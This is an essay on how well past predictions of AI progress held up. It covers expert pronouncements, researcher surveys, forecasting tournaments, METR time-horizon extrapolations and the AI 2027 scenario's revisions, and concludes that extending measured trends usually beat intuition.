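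Hinton told an audience in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software became good at spotting particular diseases in scans, but The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures.

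In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million driverless Tesla taxis for 2020. Neither happened on time. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, but then had to expand one city at a time.

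Simon, Hinton and Musk had each seen a machine do part of a job and predicted when a machine would do all of it. None of them offered a measured trend that outsiders could check, so their mistakes are not evidence against extrapolating measured trends. Because these failures were picked out by their fame, they also do not show how often experts expect too much.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid that problem by asking many researchers the same questions in advance. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The median date for writing a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could write a passable one by the end of 2022. The median date for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, was around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model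 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers were too optimistic about robots, which they expected to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022.

The 2022 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that researchers still thought it would take years for AI to write a school history essay or to answer easily googled questions better than an expert.

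The 2022 respondents gave a median date of 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. A year later, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians must come from the wording of the question. Because the dates are so sensitive to wording, they are weak evidence about when machines will reach either milestone.

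### The persuasion tournament

Forecasting contests cover nearer and more precise outcomes. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, ran one on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects). The best score on MATH was about 7%. The professional forecasters expected it to reach 13% a year later, but it reached 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. MATH was only a few months old when they made their forecasts, so they had no trend in its scores to extrapolate.

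The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was much broader. It had 169 participants and ran for four months in 2022, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other fields. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

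The institute's 2025 follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the 38 questions (out of 172) whose outcomes were known. It gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
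| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. All four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Treated as a single test, they favour the specialists by only about three to one. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make them about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

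The specialists were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000, but the machines captured 10,000. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

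Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. But many of the questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, so this result is little evidence of how well people forecast steep trends.

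### One year ahead

Forecasters did better in a survey that the website AI Digest ran around the end of 2024. The 421 respondents, mostly readers of the site's newsletter and its followers on X, predicted where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Starting level | Forecast | Outcome |
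|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
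| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact. Measured in log-odds, which account for scores being limited to between 0% and 100%, Cybench scores rose about twice as much as forecasters expected, and SWE-bench Verified scores rose about half as much as expected. Some forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench had ignored its existing trend and reasoned from how hard the tasks looked. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

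The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the forecasters were unusually bullish. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. An outdated starting figure explains part of the error, since the three companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

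Cotra came third in the survey. In a review on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate.

### Which trend line to extend

Cotra's next forecast failed within weeks. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon any AI system would have at the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the record was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth might have sped up recently, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40.

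In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours.

The table gives simple extrapolations to compare with her two forecasts. Each extrapolation starts from METR's first estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and extends it by the thirteen months from the model's release to the end of 2026.

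| METR's doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 20 hours |
| 165 days | Since 2023, before the January revision | 25 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023, after the revision | 39 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, after the revision | 105 hours |

Cotra's January median almost exactly matched an extrapolation of the data since 2023 as they stood on the day she published it, about two weeks before METR revised its figures. Her March guess is close to an extrapolation of the data since 2024. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend still has to choose where it starts, and here that choice changed the result fivefold.

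METR may never measure the true horizon for December, because Kinniment and colleagues report that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubles every 3.6 months, as they estimate, it will be about 96 hours at the end of the year. Even starting from five hours, the low end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, it would reach about 40 hours.

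Cotra also doubts that the measure will stay meaningful at that length. Few tasks inherently take one person a year, because a team can usually split a long project into shorter pieces. If AI agents can split work the same way, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high. By March she thought it was about right, because she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

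Most experts extrapolated a slower trend. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute runs of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours.

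The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025. At METR's newer estimate of one doubling every 131 days, a time horizon of 1.5 hours would have grown to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The panel's median expert predicted that an AI system would first succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks in 2030, and its median superforecaster predicted 2028. If 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, AI would reach this level in 2027 at either METR's slower doubling time of 196 days or its faster one of 131 days.

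### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected faster-than-exponential growth. In the scenario, coding agents speed up AI research so much during 2027 that AI passes human level around midyear. It reaches superintelligence, far beyond human ability, by early 2028.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 project, described how AI might develop over the next five years. Scott Alexander, who helped write the project's scenario, judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo was right about nearly everything up to 2025. Alexander lists three misses. US restrictions on chip exports to China and AI's victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted, and the rise he expected in AI-generated propaganda did not happen.

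AI progress soon fell behind the scenario. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread, pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, below the scenario's 85% for that month. One commenter read the project's graph as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours. A simple extrapolation would have been much closer. OpenAI's o3, released in the same month as the scenario, had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, and doubling that every seven months gives about 46 minutes at the end of 2025.

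The project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the quantities it could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. It had already pushed its forecasts back the previous December, when *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model had, partly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime.

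During 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. The table shows the median dates given by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An "automated coder" is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

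| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before METR's November report | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the horizons' current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue, but their predicted dates hardly changed (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,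 2026).

The November change followed METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from the study that AI had made the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up under a 4% chance of happening by November.

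Within nine months, the project had found events running behind its scenario on one measure and ahead of it on another. The 65% figure combines many published quantities, while the speed-up is an estimate for one company that rests largely on redacted evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the scenario with OpenAI's and Google's own task records and finds that the scenario ran far ahead of them.

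Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. The companies had a commercial interest in being believed, so forecasters had a reason to wait for METR, but perhaps not to give the possibility less than a 4% chance.

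Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found progress sometimes slower and sometimes faster than expected. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. In 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes several successive models as better than expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while METR estimated an overall acceleration of about 2 at Anthropic.

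### What separated better forecasts from worse

When forecasters had a measured trend, extending it usually beat both intuition and more elaborate reasoning. It would have improved the Cybench forecasts, which were too low, and the time horizon forecasts in *AI 2027*, which were too high. It failed mainly when growth changed speed. Growth sped up for AI companies' revenue in 2025 and for time horizons in 2026, so caution about a steep trend made those forecasts worse.

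Expertise helped less consistently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year of Steinhardt's contests, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* concludes that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did over the same period. Simon and Hinton were leading AI experts, and both wrongly predicted the end of whole occupations.

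Test scores have been easier to forecast than AI's effects on the world. A score has a fixed definition and a public history, whereas the number of radiologists a hospital employs also depends on demand, regulation and radiologists' other work. Forecasts of such effects have been too high for radiology and driverless cars and too low for revenue.

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark scores can fail to show how well models will do real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

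All these comparisons are based on very few outcomes. The tournament's follow-up gives four headline results on AI, and the AI Digest survey had eleven questions, all for the same year. A scorecard called *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades the eight main predictions of the essay of that name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided.

The outcomes also depend on one another. A handful of companies using similar methods produced nearly all of them, so one advance, such as reasoning models, could make many forecasts too low at once. Nearly all the contests and surveys with known results cover 2021 to 2026, when AI improved quickly, so someone who always guessed high would have looked skilful whatever their reasons.

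In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it has not yet helped to identify whose long-term estimates are right. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
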